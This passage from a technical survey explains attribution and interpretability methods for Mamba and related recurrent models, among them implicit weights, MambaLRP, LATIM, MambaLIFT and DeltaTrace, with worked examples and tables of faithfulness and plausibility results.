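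Subtracting the positive score from the negative one should remove part of that sensitivity. For raw weights, the difference is 16.8 for Mamba and 20.1 for the Transformer. For rollout, the two are almost equal, at 23.1 and 22.9. For attribution, the Transformer is well ahead, at 32.7 to Mamba's 23.0. The correction is rough, but it suggests that Mamba's advantage in the positive test is mostly due to fragility.

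They also compared the heat maps with outlines of the main object in each image, using three measures for which higher is better. Pixel accuracy is the percentage of pixels that the heat map correctly assigns to the object or the background. Mean overlap is the area shared by the heat map's region and the outlined region, divided by their combined area and averaged over object and background. Average precision measures how well the heat map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

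| Heat map | Pixel accuracy, Mamba / Transformer | Average precision, Mamba / Transformer | Mean overlap, Mamba / Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 67.6 / 59.7 | 74.9 / 77.3 | 45.1 / 36.9 |
| Rollout | 71.0 / 66.8 | 80.8 / 80.3 | 51.5 / 47.9 |
| Attribution | 74.7 / 79.3 | 81.7 / 84.9 | 54.2 / 60.6 |

These scores are useful to anyone who wants to locate objects without labeled outlines. But they measure an explanation's plausibility more than its faithfulness, because a faithful heat map for a classifier that recognises boats by the water around them would highlight the water.

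### Including the convolution and the gate

Wolf and colleagues extended the weight matrix to most of the Mamba layer. The convolution is linear, so they write it as a matrix $M$. For SiLU, they put the logistic values on the diagonal of a matrix $Z$. The gate's values form another diagonal matrix, $W$. The layer becomes

$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W\,\alpha\,Z\,M .$$

The extra parts can change which input looks most important. Suppose the recurrence gives positions 1 and 2 weights of 0.4 and 1 for the output at position 2. These weights alone make the second input look more than twice as important as the first. Suppose also that the convolution takes half of the current input and half of the previous one, the logistic values at the two positions are 0.9 and 0.6, and the gate is 0.5. The first input then reaches the output through both positions, with a total weight of 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 +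 1 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.24. The second input reaches it only through position 2, with a smaller weight of 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The same approach gives matrices for Mamba-2, whose extra normalisation becomes another diagonal matrix, and for other gated recurrent models such as Griffin and RWKV. It leaves out biases and the linear layers that mix channels but not positions.

For Vision Mamba, the larger matrix improved every score. Each cell gives the score with the recurrence's weights alone, then the score with the larger matrix.

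| Heat map | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Mean overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 17.3 → 13.3 | 34.0 → 47.7 | 45.1 → 47.3 |
| Rollout | 18.8 → 12.8 | 41.9 → 50.0 | 51.5 → 58.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 → 11.4 | 39.6 → 51.3 | 54.2 → 62.5 |

This is much stronger evidence than the comparison with the Transformer, because each arrow compares scores for the same model and both perturbation scores improve. The gains were smaller on language models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, about 2% on one perturbation test and 10% to 13% on another.

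Wolf and colleagues also removed parts of the matrix. The mean overlap for attribution fell from 62.5 to 50.6 without the convolution, to 55.8 without the gate, and only to 62.4 without SiLU. It was 53.2 with the recurrence alone, so adding the gate without the convolution seems to make the heat map worse. They note that the convolution smooths the weights. Smooth heat maps may match object outlines better just because objects are connected regions, so this experiment probably overstates the convolution's importance for faithfulness.

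The larger matrix fills in missing components, but its weights still depend on the input. $W$ and $Z$ depend on it too, so $H$ contains more quantities that would change if someone deleted a word.

### Propagating relevance backward

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's output instead of a layer's weights. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among its inputs, and so on back to the words or pixels. The shares at each layer should add up to the same total, a requirement called conservation.

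Their starting point is the gradient times the input, which conserves the total in a linear network. In Mamba it fails wherever the input multiplies something that also depends on the input. For $y = x \cdot x$ with an input of 3, the gradient times the input is 6 × 3 = 18, twice the output. They found the problem in three components and changed how the gradient passes through each:

1. In SiLU, they treat the logistic value as a constant.
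2. In the recurrence, they treat the decay, writing and reading coefficients as constants.
3. At the gate, which multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, they treat half of the product as a constant. This halves the gradient and removes the doubling.

With similar changes for normalisation and convolution, computing an explanation takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The scores add up to the model's output, except for the part contributed by the biases.

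Holding the coefficients constant has a consequence for implicit weights. The gradient of output $y_i$ with respect to input $x_j$ is then exactly the weight $\alpha_{ij}$, so the recurrence passes back a relevance of

$$R_j = \sum_i g_i\, \alpha_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $g_i$ is the modified gradient of the final score with respect to $y_i$. MambaLRP therefore uses the implicit weights rather than replacing them. It multiplies them by the content they apply to and by what the rest of the network does with the result, separately for each channel and with the sign intact. It also keeps their blind spot. In the earlier example, the word that cleared the state without adding content would get no relevance from that step.

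To measure faithfulness, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues masked inputs step by step and recorded the score of the predicted class. The table shows the area under the score curve when the least relevant inputs are masked first minus the area when the most relevant are masked first, so higher is better. The text models have 130 million parameters.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Medical biographies | Images (ImageNet) |
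|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Rollout of implicit weights | 0.66 | 2.23 | 2.43 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 1.19 | 3.13 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 3.91 | 4.72 |

Implicit weights do much better than a random order, so they contain information about what the models use. Backward propagation adds a great deal more. This comparison uses the weights of Ali and colleagues, though, so it doesn't show how MambaLRP compares with the larger matrix of Wolf and colleagues.

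The rule for the recurrence matters most. Without it, the score falls from 1.98 to 0.58 on film reviews and from 4.72 to 0.14 on images. Removing either of the other two rules lowers the score far less. The test masks whole words and patches, while gradients describe the effects of tiny changes, so the rule can do better than an ordinary gradient even though it leaves out changes in the coefficients. In the case of $x \cdot x$, the weight gave the exact effect of replacing the input with zero, and the gradient gave twice that effect.

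Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to study how Mamba uses long texts. When a 130-million-parameter model continued documents of up to 8,192 tokens, most of the relevant tokens were among the last few, but others were spread over the whole document. In one case, the model completed an album's release date as 1972, and the method highlighted earlier mentions of dates.

### One vector for each input token

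Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, split a layer's output forward instead. For each output position $i$ and input token $j$, they compute a vector $T_i(x_j)$ containing everything that token added to the output through the convolution, the recurrence, the gate and the final linear layer:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} T_i(x_j).$$

This keeps the direction of each contribution, which a single weight per position discards. A heat map needs a number, however, and they compare several ways to get one. The simplest is the vector's length, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for Transformers. Another, called ALTI, measures how much closer the contribution is to the output than zero is:

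$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\big),$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the earlier example of four weighted vectors, length ranked the canceling pair first, although nearly all of the output came from position D. ALTI gives both members of the pair zero and D 89% of the total. A third variant multiplies each contribution by the vector of the predicted word and combines the layers.

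*Contribution Weights* (2026) uses similar scores for Transformers, combining attention weights with the relative length and direction of the vectors. These scores predicted the effect of removing tokens better than raw or value-weighted attention did.

#### The approximation

SiLU prevents an exact split of the output into one part per token, because the convolution adds up several tokens before SiLU applies, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For example, if two tokens each contribute 1, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is about 1.46. The error is worse when contributions cancel. SiLU(3) + SiLU(−3) is about 2.72, although SiLU(0) is 0. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, and applying SiLU to each token's part separately had the smallest error.

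They also removed SiLU before the recurrence in a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, which makes the split exact, and then continued training the model. Translation quality hardly changed, with a COMET score of 83.3 compared with 83.4 for the original model. The error rate of the word alignments extracted from the model fell from 0.47 to 0.46. In the original model, the approximation error was 0.21 in the first 16 layers and 0.57 in the last 16, so it's reassuring that removing this error barely improved the alignments. Again, only the sum is exact, since the recurrence's coefficients still depend on the input.

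#### Copying with known answers

Copying is an unusually clear test because the model should produce each token from the matching position in the input string. Pitorro and Treviso trained models with 13 million parameters to repeat strings of 50 tokens. They counted the matching position and the positions immediately before and after it as correct. They measured average precision, which is 1 if every correct pair of output and input positions ranks above every incorrect pair.

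| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit weights | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined |
| LATIM, length | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LATIM, ALTI | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| LATIM, predicted word | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Splitting the output into vectors makes a large difference for Mamba-2 but gives a modest gain for Mamba-1, where even the best heat map misses much of the expected pattern. The best scoring rule also differs between the two models.

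MambaLRP's low score is harder to interpret, because it did well in the masking tests. Its area under the curve, another measure from the same experiment, was 0.40, where chance gives 0.5. Noise alone would give a score near chance, so MambaLRP seems to have consistently highlighted tokens marked as wrong in the answer key. Some of these tokens may matter to the model. To copy a string, a model has to keep track of its place, and it could naturally use the most recently copied tokens to do so. The test also used heat maps from the one layer where each model had learned to copy, and MambaLRP covers the whole path from the output back to the input.

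Translation results support the idea that the ranking of methods depends on the task. On German–English sentences with human alignments, MambaLRP had an alignment error of 0.50 for the smaller Mamba-1 model, while the LATIM variant that also combines layers had 0.68. LATIM's vector lengths had the lowest error, 0.46, and implicit weights had the highest, 0.84. The 0.46 and 0.84 figures come from each method's best layer, which can't be identified without reference alignments. Alignment error also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

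#### From the state to the prediction

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) applies a forward split to video classifiers. It unrolls the recurrence only at the position that the classifier reads, so it needs only one forward pass. With the coefficients fixed, the state at that position splits exactly into contributions from each token. The contributions to a class score are only first-order estimates, because the method ignores how later layers transform each token's contribution.

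The final normalisation causes part of the difficulty. It removes the length of the vector before classification, so a token that only makes the vector longer should get no credit, but it would get some if the method used the classifier's weights directly. Trędowicz and colleagues correct for this, for the shift caused by the convolution, and for some frames being closer to the classification token in the scan. They also reduce the score of any region whose contributions in different layers cancel. In their tests, READ was competitive with methods that need much more computation.

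### Explaining a difference between two inputs

An explanation can account for changes in the coefficients by comparing the actual input with a reference, such as a masked text or a noise image. If $y = ab$ and both factors change, then

$$\Delta y = \bar b\,\Delta a + \bar a\,\Delta b ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two runs and a bar is the average of the two values. For $y = x \cdot x$ and a change from 1 to 3, both averages are 2, so each factor accounts for 2 × 2 = 4. The total is 8, the true difference between 9 and 1.

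*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) applies this rule to VMamba, an image model, and extends it to the product of three factors that writes each input to the state. Unlike MambaLRP, it gives credit to the coefficients. It was significantly more faithful than MambaLRP when the test replaced pixels with the average color. When the test blurred the pixels instead, it was equivalent to MambaLRP on the larger model and no worse on the smaller one. Together with the failure of ordinary gradients in the MambaLRP experiments, these results suggest that the problem comes from using infinitesimal changes to predict large ones, not from counting the coefficients in itself.

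*DeltaTrace* applies the same idea to language models, including those with Gated DeltaNet layers, where even the choice of what to weight is open because the delta rule has two exact sets of weights. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and again with the selected tokens masked by an end-of-sequence token. Keep the response fixed and measure the change in its log-probability.
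2. For each operation, compute how much its output changed relative to its inputs. For a function of one number, this is the slope of the line between the two observed points, rather than the derivative at one of them.
3. Pass these slopes backward through the network. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the changes in values, keys, queries and gates all receive a share.
4. Multiply each token's slope by the change in its input vector. The resulting contributions can be positive or negative, and they add up to the measured change.

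The deletion tests in *DeltaTrace* measure faithfulness by masking the highest-ranked tokens first and recording how quickly the response loses probability. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, the method did better than the earlier FlashTrace on 9 of 13 tasks by one measure and on 12 by another. On mathematics problems, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 0.264 for DeltaTrace and 0.378 for FlashTrace. FlashTrace did better when a prompt asked for eight separate items, scoring 0.370 against 0.403. The deletion test uses the same end-of-sequence token as DeltaTrace's reference, which probably favors DeltaTrace.

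Another test compared the rankings with annotated evidence, which again measures plausibility. For questions that require several facts, *DeltaTrace* found all the supporting facts within 30% of the text in 95.8% of cases, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace.

Contributions that add up to a measured effect don't predict the result of removing a single token. For example, with $y = x_1 x_2$, inputs of 2 and 5, and a reference of zero, each input gets a contribution of 5, but removing either one alone lowers the output by 10. Kakati and Puhan note that their own method's shares account for the total difference but don't estimate the effects of separate interventions or establish what caused the prediction.

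### Comparison with human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared heat maps with recordings of where people looked. This measures plausibility, because people and models may use different parts of an image. They also say that resembling human gaze does not make a model better. They used MambaLRP for a Vision Mamba model and other methods for a convolutional network and a vision Transformer, so differences between the models could also come from the methods.

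On chest X-rays, Vision Mamba's heat maps scored 0.82 and 0.87 on two measures of overlap with a radiologist's gaze, where 1 means identical, but their correlation with the gaze was −0.01. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the heat maps highlighted the right places with the wrong intensities. On natural images, the agreement was poor.

The overlap scores alone don't support that conclusion, because two diffuse heat maps overlap no matter where their peaks are. For example, if a person's gaze is split across four regions of an image in shares of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and the heat map in shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the correlation is zero, but the overlap measure based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.99.

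The gaze data for the X-rays also came from a single radiologist, and the comparison discarded all negative relevance. Vision Mamba classified 63.6% of the test X-rays correctly, compared with 81.3% for the fully trained vision Transformer. Freezing most of the Transformer's parameters raised its overlap with the radiologist's gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 and lowered its accuracy to 73.8%.
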